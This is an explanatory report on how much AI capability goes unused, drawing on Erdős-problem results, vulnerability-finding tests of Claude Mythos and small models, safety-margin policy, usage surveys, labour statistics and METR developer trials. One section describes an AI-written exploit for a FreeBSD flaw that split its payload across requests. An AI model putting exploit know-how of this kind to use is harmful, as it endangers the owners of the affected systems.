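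According to The Intrinsic Perspective, whose writer read the transcript, Ma told GPT-5.5 Pro that a disproof was already known, asked it for a few profound ideas, and then asked it to develop one of them. The writer considers this minimal help that anyone could automate.

The hint helped more than that suggests, because a solver who knows the conjecture is false knows to look for a counterexample. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that experts had spent more effort trying to prove the conjecture than to disprove it, and that the few who looked for a counterexample were unlikely to pursue such a tedious construction without some sign of success. The hint provided such a sign. If Ma also chose which idea to develop, with the published proof in mind, that choice was a second hint.

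One way to measure the value of a hint is to count the runs needed to replace it. A user who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true can tell the model in some runs that somebody has proved it and in others that somebody has disproved it. If the model develops five ideas in each case, that makes ten runs instead of one, which is a lot more but still feasible for a determined user working on a single problem. What the user tells the model doesn't have to be true. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who found that GPT-5.2 made little headway when they told it that a problem was unsolved. They learned to mislead it by presenting the problem as easier than it was.

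Someone who doesn't know which problem to choose faces much more work. Ten runs on each of the roughly 650 Erdős problems still open would produce about 6,500 attempted proofs, most of them wrong, and somebody would have to check them. OpenAI's model managed that search without being told which problem to choose, though OpenAI also had mathematicians to check the result.

Other evidence suggests people had been underusing the public models. Gowers had already given GPT-5.5 Pro open problems in number theory, and The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research* quotes him as saying he did nothing clever with the prompts. The model took less than two hours. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that Price solved a long-standing Erdős problem by giving GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem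 statement. Quanta Magazine reports that, before May, most new AI results on these problems had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models.

A little evidence points the other way. In the Hacker News discussion of *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, one user recalled trying GPT-5.5 Pro on this problem and giving up because it made so many mistakes. One anonymous failure is weak evidence, but so is one success when nobody has reported how many attempts came before it. The Intrinsic Perspective also doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 Pro could search the web, where the disproof was available by then. Ma's result makes it likely that the older model had the latent ability, but its success rate is unknown.

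### Mythos and the small models

A similar dispute had begun a month earlier over computer security. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected organisations, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, for which Mythos also wrote an attack that gave an intruder full control of the machine.

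The security company AISLE showed the same flawed code to eight small, cheap models. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system, was harder because it involved an arithmetic overflow. Only one model recovered the whole chain of reasoning, and another classified the code as secure.

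AISLE gave the models only the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, though, explained where the function's data came from and asked them to look for security problems. Mythos had started from entire programs. Fort acknowledges that the tests don't show small models finding and exploiting such a flaw by themselves. No model in AISLE's tests had to trawl the search space, so the tests are not enough to support The Intrinsic Perspective's claim that existing models could replicate Anthropic's flagship exploit by doing so.

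The small models were also poor at identifying sound code. After an outsider raised the question, AISLE tested six of them three times each on a repaired version of the FreeBSD function. All six had found the flaw in the original code every time, but in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code they reported a flaw that was no longer there. Only GPT-OSS-120b got every run right.

At that rate, false alarms would far outnumber real flaws in an actual search. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions, 100 of them flawed, and a model reads each using 5,000 tokens. At 11 cents per million tokens, the scan costs $55. If the model catches every flaw but also flags two thirds of the sound functions, it returns 100 real flaws among about 66,700 reports. At ten minutes each, a person would need about 11,000 hours to check them. The rate should be lower in an actual search, because repaired code that closely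 resembles flawed code is a hard case, but even a 2% rate would produce about 2,000 false alarms.

Mythos and the smaller models also differed in how they approached writing an attack. The FreeBSD attack had to deliver over 1,000 bytes of code, but the flaw let through only about 304 bytes at a time. Mythos split the code across 15 requests. When AISLE described the problem to the smaller models, none proposed that solution. Some suggested alternatives that looked plausible, but AISLE did not run them.

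AISLE has a commercial interest in the answer. Its system for finding and repairing flaws can use models from any developer, so it benefits if customers accept Fort's conclusion that the advantage lies in the system rather than the model. However, AISLE published the full transcripts and added the unfavourable results on repaired code to its article. The tests support the narrower conclusion that cheap models can recognise some serious flaws once somebody has shown them where to look. Anthropic's evidence is also limited, because a list of what Mythos found doesn't show what an older model would have found with the same software and the same money.

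### A fair test of the older model

Both disputes need the same control. Someone has to give the older and newer models the same problem, harness, budget and hints, let each try several times, and check their answers in the same way. If only the newer model succeeds, it has an ability that the older one lacks under those conditions. If both succeed, the older model already had the announced ability, and its safety assessment may need revision.

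Developers rarely publish enough for outsiders to do this. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the most impressive mathematical results have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about the experiments behind them. A user who doesn't know which harness was used and types only the question into an older model will learn very little if it fails.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) ran something close to the right control in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom, who maintains the Erdős problems website, picked 68 open conjectures that he considered interesting and difficult. Five models each got one attempt at every conjecture, with the same harness, $300 and 72 hours. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6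 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, settled none.

Astra settled two conjectures and the four older models settled none. The difference is small, but later attempts make luck an unlikely explanation. Astra settled one of the two conjectures in all six of its attempts and the other in all four, always for less than $300. An older model with even a 50% chance of settling each one would miss both a quarter of the time, and all four older models would miss both only about once in 256 trials.

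The study also shows how hard it is to keep conditions equal. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers charged its work at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Some attempts spent more than $540. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by discarding a solution that had cost $405, but Astra had paced its work using an incorrect budget display. Requiring proofs in Lean may also hide ability, because a model could find a long proof and still score zero if it didn't finish the Lean version. OpenAI's proof on unit distances took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but a later version in Lean ran to 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI.

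Astra soon settled three more conjectures with larger budgets and different settings, bringing its total to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test. The model was the same throughout, so its original score of two out of 68 was not its limit. The older models didn't get these extra attempts, and the comparison included GPT-5.5 but not GPT-5.5 Pro. The result shows that Astra is better at $300 per problem, but not what the other models could do at $3,000.

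*What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. Gowers suspects that language models succeed by trying many ideas, not necessarily novel ones, until one works. If so, an older model with a larger budget may reach some of the same results. He suggests giving a carefully designed set of problems to less powerful models, shielded to some extent from the mathematical literature, to see which kinds they can solve.

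A thorough comparison would therefore have two parts. The first would give both models the same harness and budget, to show whether the new model is better. The second would let skilled people choose the best harness for the older model and raise its budget until it stopped improving, to show whether the ability is new. Safety decisions depend more on the second part, because an attacker who has the older model is not limited to the harness and budget used in the first.

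### Adding a safety margin

A safety margin is an amount added to a model's test result to allow for capability that people may find after the test. Davidson and colleagues propose a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a capability level below the one that now seems dangerous. METR's example protocol for testing includes a margin for the same reason. The developer could improve the model before the next round of tests, or malicious or reckless outsiders could improve it, particularly if someone steals its weights (the numbers that make it work).

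Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 set its buffer at six times "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also counts better methods. It required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. The October 2024 version called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase or after six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and other elicitation. Anthropic has since revised the policy and these numbers no longer apply, but they show what such a margin can cover.

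On a benchmark where ten times the computation adds 10 points, a sixfold buffer equals 10 × log₁₀ 6, or about 8 points. An enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 adds 7 points, which fits within the buffer, but one with a gain of 20 adds 13, which exceeds it. Many of the enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' survey had gains of at least 20. However, their estimates often start from models with little tuning, and a buffer has to cover only what the testers had not already tried.

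The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires a safety margin but leaves developers the hard task of choosing its size. The margin must account for, among other things, improvements in capability after the assessment and tests that failed to draw out what the model could do. For their most capable models, signatories must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

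A developer can get that number from its older models. Suppose a model completed 30% of a set of attack tasks at release, and testers run it again a year later with the best current harness and a larger budget. If it now completes 42%, a year of better methods has added 12 points, or about one a month. Repeating this with several models would show how much the figure varies. The control for new capabilities requires the same runs, so a laboratory that does either job has done most of the work for the other.

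Suppose a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards once a model can complete 50% of those tasks. A new model completes 32%, with a margin of error that reaches up to 38%, so it is below the threshold. But the developer's older models gained 8 points when outside specialists built harnesses for them soon after release, and one point a month after that. The next test is six months away. Adding the same gains to the upper end of the new model's estimate gives 38 + 8 + 6 = 52%, which is above the threshold.

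Testing again after three months would bring the total down to 49, and the model would narrowly pass. More frequent testing therefore permits a smaller margin, but only if the developer can still act on a bad result. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers or add safeguards to it, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The margin for an open model therefore has to cover every improvement people may make for as long as they use it. At one point a month, the example model would need 12 points of margin for each year of use.

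Adding up the worst case for every item may well be too cautious, since the errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. If the margin is so large that nearly every model fails, the test no longer distinguishes the dangerous ones, and useful products are delayed for safeguards they don't need. METR's small and uncertain gain of 8 points is the best argument for a smaller margin. That argument would be weak if people can run a model a hundred times longer than METR ran GPT-4, or if the task is one that the model's developer never tuned it to do.

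Points are also a poor unit near the bottom of a scale. The four models that scored zero on the Erdős conjectures may have been close to a proof or nowhere near one, and adding 8 points to their scores doesn't show which. Testers can get more information from partial credit, easier versions of the task or a time horizon at a stated budget.

Retesting only at fixed intervals can miss improvements in an old model between tests. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with extra parallel computing, and OpenAI generally treated the ordinary version's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's. Yet Ma used the Pro version to reproduce the disproof. A developer should retest a model when it sells the model with much more computing or new tools, and when a stronger model appears that could write a better harness for it.

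## Measuring how much of the capability is used, and to what effect

Developers can retest a model whenever they like, but nobody can observe everything people do with AI. Economists use surveys, company spending and AI developers' logs to estimate how much people use AI, and they look for its effects in statistics on jobs and profits. Published figures for AI use in 2026 range from 16% to 69% because these sources measure such different things.

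### Counting users

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses asking whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that did rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis by the consultancy Kent Applied. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) averaged six successive surveys and found that 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 22.1% of those with 10 to 19.

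The Bureau has changed its question twice, which makes the trend hard to follow. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about any business function, and *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of firms answering yes rose from about 10% to about 18%. Joining the two series would make the change of question look like a surge in adoption. On 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence". The new wording mentions the old name, but a firm that uses a simple chatbot may still hesitate to say it uses super intelligence.

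Other organisations count differently. Ramp, a corporate card provider, tracks which businesses in its data pay for AI, and the FRED Blog reports the results in *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Gallup surveys employees, most recently for *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026).

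| Group | What counts as using AI | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses | Any business use in the past two weeks | 24.6% | Early October 2026 |
| US businesses with 250 or more employees | The same | 40.7% | Average of six surveys to early October 2026 |
| Businesses in Ramp's data | Paying for an AI product or service | Over 50% | September 2026 |
| Firms in the four-country executive survey | Active use | 69% | Published in early 2026 |
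| US employees | Use at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Third quarter of 2026 |
| US employees | Daily use at work | 16% | Third quarter of 2026 |

The figures for firms don't distinguish between a business where one person asks a chatbot to tidy an email and a business that has handed its accounts to agents. The typical firm is much closer to the first. Tabarrok reports that 85% of the US businesses that use generative AI use it to write or edit documents and email, and only 13% use it for coding. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. Ramp's figure can also miss firms that use AI every day, because it leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software.

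Counting firms also gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a bank with 30,000. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted summary of Census research, reports that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025 and early 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. The weighted figure is more useful for estimating how much work AI affects, but it is still too high because many people at firms that use AI don't use it.

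### Observed exposure

Usage logs contain detail that surveys lack. In March 2026, Anthropic published a study by its economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, who used the company's logs to build a measure called observed exposure. It estimates how much of a job consists of tasks that AI could speed up and that people already do with AI at work. They calculate it in five steps.

1. They take the tasks that make up each job from O*NET, a US database covering about 800 occupations.
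2. They look up whether AI could speed up each task, using ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise.
3. They check Anthropic's records of how people use its model, Claude. A feasible task counts as covered if the records contain enough work-related use of it.
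4. They give a covered task full weight if Claude does it automatically and half weight if Claude only assists a person.
5. They average the results across the job, weighting each task by the share of working time it takes.

Suppose people in a job spend 50% of their time on tasks that Claude automates, 30% on tasks where it assists, and 20% on tasks that don't appear in the records. The job's observed exposure is 0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.65, or 65%.

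Computer and mathematical occupations have a feasibility score of 94% in the 2023 ratings, but their observed exposure is only 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any single occupation, at 75%. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, have jobs with no observed exposure.

The scores for computing don't establish that people in the field do a third of their work with AI, or that they could do nearly all of it that way. Coverage can overstate use because a task counts for a whole occupation once the logs contain enough of it, however many people still do it by hand. If only one worker in ten in the 65% job used Claude, the score would still be 65%, although AI would play a part in just 8% of the job's total hours (0.1 × 0.8). The half weight for assistance can make the score understate use. If Claude only ever assisted, a score of 33%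 would mean that people were using it on tasks filling 66% of working time.

The feasibility score is also uncertain. It reflects what language models could do in early 2023, so it probably misses tasks that have become feasible since. About 3% of the Claude use in the study was on tasks rated zero. The score may also include tasks that models can't do well enough, because the raters judged whether AI could save time and nobody tested the quality of a model's work on each task. One task with a full score is authorising drug refills and giving prescription information to pharmacies. Anthropic had never observed Claude doing it, and suggests that legal constraints, software requirements or the need for human checks may explain why some feasible tasks don't appear in the usage data.

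All the usage data also come from one company, Anthropic. If accountants mostly use ChatGPT, or an assistant built into their spreadsheet, their tasks will look uncovered even though they use AI. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), programming made up 36% of the conversations sampled from Claude's chat service. The data should therefore be most complete for computing, and more of the gap in other fields may be due to Anthropic's customer base.

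Classifying the logs requires judgement, and Anthropic uses Claude to do it. When Appel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify conversations from August 2025, it labelled 49% as automation. The older Sonnet 3.7 labelled 45% of the same conversations that way. Observed exposure gives automation twice the weight of assistance, so changing the classifier can change the measure even if nobody works differently.

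The 61-point difference between 94% and 33% reflects legal limits, optimistic ratings and work done on competitors' models as well as unused capability. Observed exposure is more useful for ranking jobs and for following one job over time. In one modest check of this kind, each ten points of extra exposure went with 0.6 points less employment growth between 2024 and 2034, as projected by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The feasibility ratings alone show no such relationship.

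### Effects on jobs and profits

If AI were displacing many workers, unemployment should rise first in the jobs where people use it most. Anthropic compared the unemployment rate of workers in the top quarter of observed exposure with that of the 30% who had none. The gap between the two rates had grown slightly since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but the increase was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

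The test could detect a difference of about one percentage point. Unemployment in the exposed group was about 3%. A doubling, like that of overall US unemployment during the 2007–09 recession, would bring it to 6% and be obvious, but an increase to 3.5% could easily go unnoticed. The most exposed quarter of a workforce of 160 million is 40 million people, so that half-point increase would mean 200,000 more unemployed people. The comparison would also miss any effect that raised unemployment equally in both groups.

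Some job losses never show up as unemployment, because people quickly find other work, retire or go back to college. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect, on average, that AI will cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years. If the same cut applied to the whole economy and fell entirely on the most exposed quarter of workers, it would remove 2.8% of their jobs. Unemployment in that group would rise by one percentage point, enough to detect, only if more than a third of the people who lost those jobs were out of work and looking for a job at the same time. The test is therefore good evidence against mass displacement so far, but weak evidence against the smaller effect that executives expect.

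Asking firms directly avoids that problem. In the Census Bureau's supplement for November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms said that AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Tabarrok considers this unusually direct evidence, given the size of the sample. But the answers depend on managers knowing how many people they would have employed without AI. A firm that loses customers to a competitor with better AI might also cut jobs without attributing the cuts to AI.

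The same supplement contains an early sign of change. AI had taken over employees' tasks in about a tenth of the firms using it. Among those firms, the share reporting that it had taken over a large number of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years. Because the group is so small, this increase would barely change an average across all firms.

Evidence on productivity and profits is similarly thin. Nine in ten executives in the four-country survey reported that AI had no effect on their firms' productivity over the past three years, though they expect an average gain of 1.4% over the next three. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, no higher than before. Even accurately reported profits can miss AI's benefits, because competition can pass the gains on to customers. If every law firm halves both the cost of reviewing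 a contract and the price it charges, clients benefit but the firms' profits may not rise.

The clearest signs of a possible effect so far are among young people looking for their first jobs. Anthropic found that 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in exposed occupations at a 14% lower rate after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, with no such fall among workers over 25. The result was barely statistically significant, and TechInformed notes that Anthropic had to correct reversed labels on the chart behind it. Such a slowdown can leave unemployment figures for these occupations unchanged, because the survey has no previous occupation to record for someone who has never worked.

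Other studies disagree about whether AI is responsible. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford estimate that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs is 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that permanent hiring has also fallen more for young people in exposed occupations since late 2022, but finds no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found little sign that AI had cut hiring substantially. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

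The Canadian result is a reason for caution about attributing the decline to AI. Interest rates were rising sharply when ChatGPT came out, and firms that want to save money often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. A general slowdown can't by itself explain why exposed jobs did worse in the US and France, but those jobs may have been more sensitive to the slowdown. AI plausibly caused part of the decline among young workers, but none of these studies establishes how large that part is.

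### Heavy users and typical users

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) gives the detail behind Osborne's comparison of power users with typical ones. OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, which a model generates while working out an answer, for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. The subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median subscriber, and almost three times as many per message. Heavy users therefore seem to send more messages and ask harder questions. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber.

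These ratios compare people with one another, not with what the model can do. The most active 5% of a library's members probably borrow many times more books than the median member, but that doesn't prove the others are missing out. A median subscriber who wants recipes and help with letters may already be getting everything useful the model can offer. OpenAI concedes that its proxy doesn't accurately measure the most its tools can do, but argues that the true overhang is larger than the proxy suggests.

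Reasoning tokens also measure effort rather than results. A model that repeats its reasoning without making progress uses more of them than one that finds the answer at once. If OpenAI released a more efficient model, the count could fall while people got more done.

A simpler statistic in the same report is more persuasive. Among monthly users of ChatGPT Enterprise, 19% had never tried its data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning, though they had paid access to both. Some surely had no need for these features, but others would almost certainly have benefited from them.

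OpenAI has a commercial interest here. The January report ends by offering governments help through OpenAI for Countries, which Osborne leads. Elsewhere OpenAI describes usage-based products that let customers spend more as they find more value, so it earns more when a typical user becomes a heavy one. Its counts may well be accurate, but it chose to measure the overhang by how much people use what it sells, and outsiders can't check the logs.

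OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* later applied the same idea to firms, ranking business customers each month by output tokens per active user. In June 2026, firms in the top tenth generated 8.3 times as many tokens per user as firms in the middle tenth, up from 2.6 times in January. An earlier edition measured "intelligence" per worker and reported a gap of 3.5 times, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on the unit.

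Much of the increase since January probably comes from agents. By June, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was producing 64% of the tokens that business customers generated with Codex and ChatGPT combined. An agent that spends an hour editing files and running tests writes far more text than a chatbot answering a question, so a firm's token count can multiply without a matching rise in useful output. The gap between leading and typical firms looks much smaller when measured by the share of people using a tool. At the leading firms, 21% of weekly users used plugins, which connect an agent to a company's own data and tools, compared with 9% at typical firms. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026), which accompanied the figures, advises executives to narrow the gap by extending agents beyond engineering.

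These comparisons, though flawed, show why an average is a poor guide to what AI is doing. If 95 of 100 workers use AI for 1% of their work and the other five use it for 60%, the average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 60, or about 4%. The average would be much the same if all 100 used it for an hour and a half a week. But the five heavy users have reorganised their jobs around AI and may be leaving agents to run unattended. Any large gains or serious accidents are likely to start with these five, and a survey that reports only the average will not show that they exist.

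### Inside the AI laboratories

The heaviest users on record work at the companies that build the models. The median OpenAI researcher used $14 worth of AI a day in late March 2026, according to Tunguz, a technology investor. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) put the figure above $600 by mid-August. By October it was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026). The increase is roughly 170-fold in about seven months. All three figures use the prices outside customers pay, so OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

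Hours of use also rose. Before June, agents across OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human labour, and by October for 5.7, or about 46 hours per researcher per day. Use is uneven even within the organisation. In August the median researcher used $600 of AI a day, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers now use $23,000 a day.

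The national surveys show no comparable change. The Census Bureau's overall figure rose by about seven percentage points in eleven months, while one organisation went from occasional use to several agents per person. A few thousand people can completely change how they work without noticeably affecting a national statistic.

An agent that runs for 46 hours may not complete 46 hours of work. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from choosing tasks better. OpenAI found that over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. In October, interviewees still complained about poor research judgement and "AI slop".

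Some evidence suggests that heavy use has a real effect. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. In a separate assessment published in November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.

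The effect appears where use is heaviest, as one would expect if the models are strong and most people use them little. The evidence is far from conclusive, because METR had no comparison group, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the 26% figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. But an effect of this size is very different from the experience of the nine in ten executives who see no change.

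The laboratories show how far use can go under nearly ideal conditions, so they are a better guide to the upper end of the range than to the middle. Their staff write code, which a computer can often check, and know the tools better than anyone. The laboratories also don't pay the list price. A hospital that bought the same number of tokens per employee would have much less suitable work to use them on.

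### Models the public can't use

Sometimes people don't use a model because its developer won't let them. The general public had no access to Claude Mythos Preview or the OpenAI model behind the unit distance proof when their developers announced what the models had done. In October, OpenAI published further mathematical results from an internal model, and the public could read the proofs but couldn't ask the model the same questions.

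Safety concerns can lead a company to restrict its own use of a model. On 7 August, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments after preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest level of concern in the company's safety framework. Over the following week, the computing that OpenAI assigned to training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers shifted about 85% of the freed computing to other models, so the total hardly changed. Anyone tracking only total computing would have seen almost no sign that OpenAI had restricted its most capable model.

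Surveys of AI use also don't distinguish between models. When the Census Bureau asks whether a business used AI, a yes could refer to the newest model or to one that is three years old, and a model that nobody can buy can't affect the answer. When a developer withholds a model, the lack of public use reflects that decision and provides no information about how useful or dangerous the model would be if the public could use it.

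Restrictions can also end much faster than habits change. By early November, Willison was using GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT to redraw a chart of the Census figures, less than three months after OpenAI moved the model into secure environments.

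## Telling unused capability from capability that was never there

People also avoid a model when it isn't good enough for their work. In a survey of AI use, a hospital that has never tried a capable model gives the same answer as one that tried a model and stopped because it made too many mistakes. Training and encouragement might help the first hospital, but the second may need a better model.

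### What benchmarks leave out

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI researchers consistently overestimate the technology's impact because they rely on benchmarks with poor construct validity. A test has construct validity if it measures what people use it to measure. GPT-4 did very well on the bar exam, but the exam lacks construct validity as a test of whether a model can practise law.

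People tend to build benchmarks from tasks that are easy to score. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to test because it has clear right answers. Automating the preparation of legal filings would change the profession far more, but filings are harder to score because good lawyers disagree about strategy. Programming benchmarks likewise favour self-contained problems that a computer can check. If models are also better at tasks that are easy to score, benchmarks will overstate the models' usefulness more often than they understate it.

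This argument gives the direction of the error but not its size. To measure the size, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend building the application and testing it with professionals in realistic conditions. When they wrote, such "uplift" studies generally showed modest benefits, mostly from helping professionals rather than replacing them.

They also describe a "capability-reliability gap", in which a system can do a task but not consistently enough for people to rely on it. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly developers could expand testing on real roads, whereas a chess program can practise against itself without putting anyone at risk. The same problem exists in a milder form for agents that book travel or answer customers' questions.

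Small error rates add up over a long task. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time and nobody corrects its mistakes, it completes the whole task only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time.

An unreliable model can still save time if its mistakes are quick to find. Suppose a task takes T minutes by hand, the model succeeds with probability p, and prompting, waiting and checking take c minutes. If the person redoes every failure by hand, the expected time with AI is c + (1 − p)T, which is less than T only when c is less than pT. With p at 50% and c at 30 minutes, a newcomer who would need three hours saves an hour on average. An expert who would need only 40 minutes loses ten minutes on average, even though the model is equally capable in both cases.

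### Two diagnostic comparisons

Analysts can separate unused capability from missing capability by changing one thing at a time, either the model or its integration. Integration here means the harness, the tools and data the model can reach, and the way people organise their work around it.

- **Hold the model fixed and improve its integration.** If results rise, the model had capability that people weren't using.
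- **Hold the integration fixed and change the model.** If results rise, the older model lacked capability that the newer one has, at least with that integration.

Starace kept the model fixed and found that a different harness raised Claude Opus 4.7's score by at least 14 points. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on the same Erdős conjectures, using the same harness for each. In most other evidence, the effects of the model and the harness are harder to separate, because developers tend to improve both together.

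Suppose an old model completes 10% of a set of tasks in an old harness, and a new model completes 40% in a new one. You can't tell from those two results how much of the 30-point gain came from the model. Now suppose the old model completes 12% in the new harness, and the new model completes 20% in the old one. The new harness adds only 2 points for the old model but 20 for the new one, perhaps because the old model couldn't make good use of the extra tools. The old model mostly lacked the capability to do the tasks, while the new model has capability that goes unused in the old harness, where it completes half as many tasks as it does in the new one.

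Both comparisons can mislead. If a better harness doesn't help, improvements nobody has tried still might. A new model may do better because it needs less help. For example, in the unit distance dispute, GPT-5.5 Pro needed a hint to reach a disproof that OpenAI's newer model had found without one.

### METR's developer trials

METR has run two uplift studies of programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to list real tasks in large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The 246 tasks took about two hours each. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a random draw then determined whether they could use AI for it. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's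 Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers defined each task before the draw, so they couldn't inflate the result by splitting the same work into more tasks when they used AI.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts 38%. The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times, so they were reasonable estimators in general but misjudged the effect of AI.

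Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. One was low reliability, which looks like missing capability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Another was that the models lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, which better integration might have supplied. A third was the developers' own expertise, which left the AI less time to save. The trial compared AI with no AI, so it didn't measure how much a better model or better integration would have helped.

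Inexperience with the tools is a less likely explanation. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down by about as much as the others, and developers showed no clear sign of learning over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. But they used few tokens, and Becker and colleagues don't rule out that better prompts or harnesses would have produced a speedup. In preliminary tests on several of the same projects, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a working solution, but they typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Automated tests of whether the code works could therefore pass a solution that the project's reviewers would send back.

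METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. It again randomized whether developers could use AI for each task. By then, many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither estimate is clearly different from zero.

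METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept tasks out of the study that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

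This kind of selection makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI saves 5% of the time on 70% of them and 50% on the other 30%. The average saving is 0.70 × 5% + 0.30 × 50%, or 18.5%. If the developer submits only the tasks where AI helps little, the trial will measure a saving of 5%. Some developers also failed to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If those were the slowest tasks, leaving them out makes working by hand look faster than it was.

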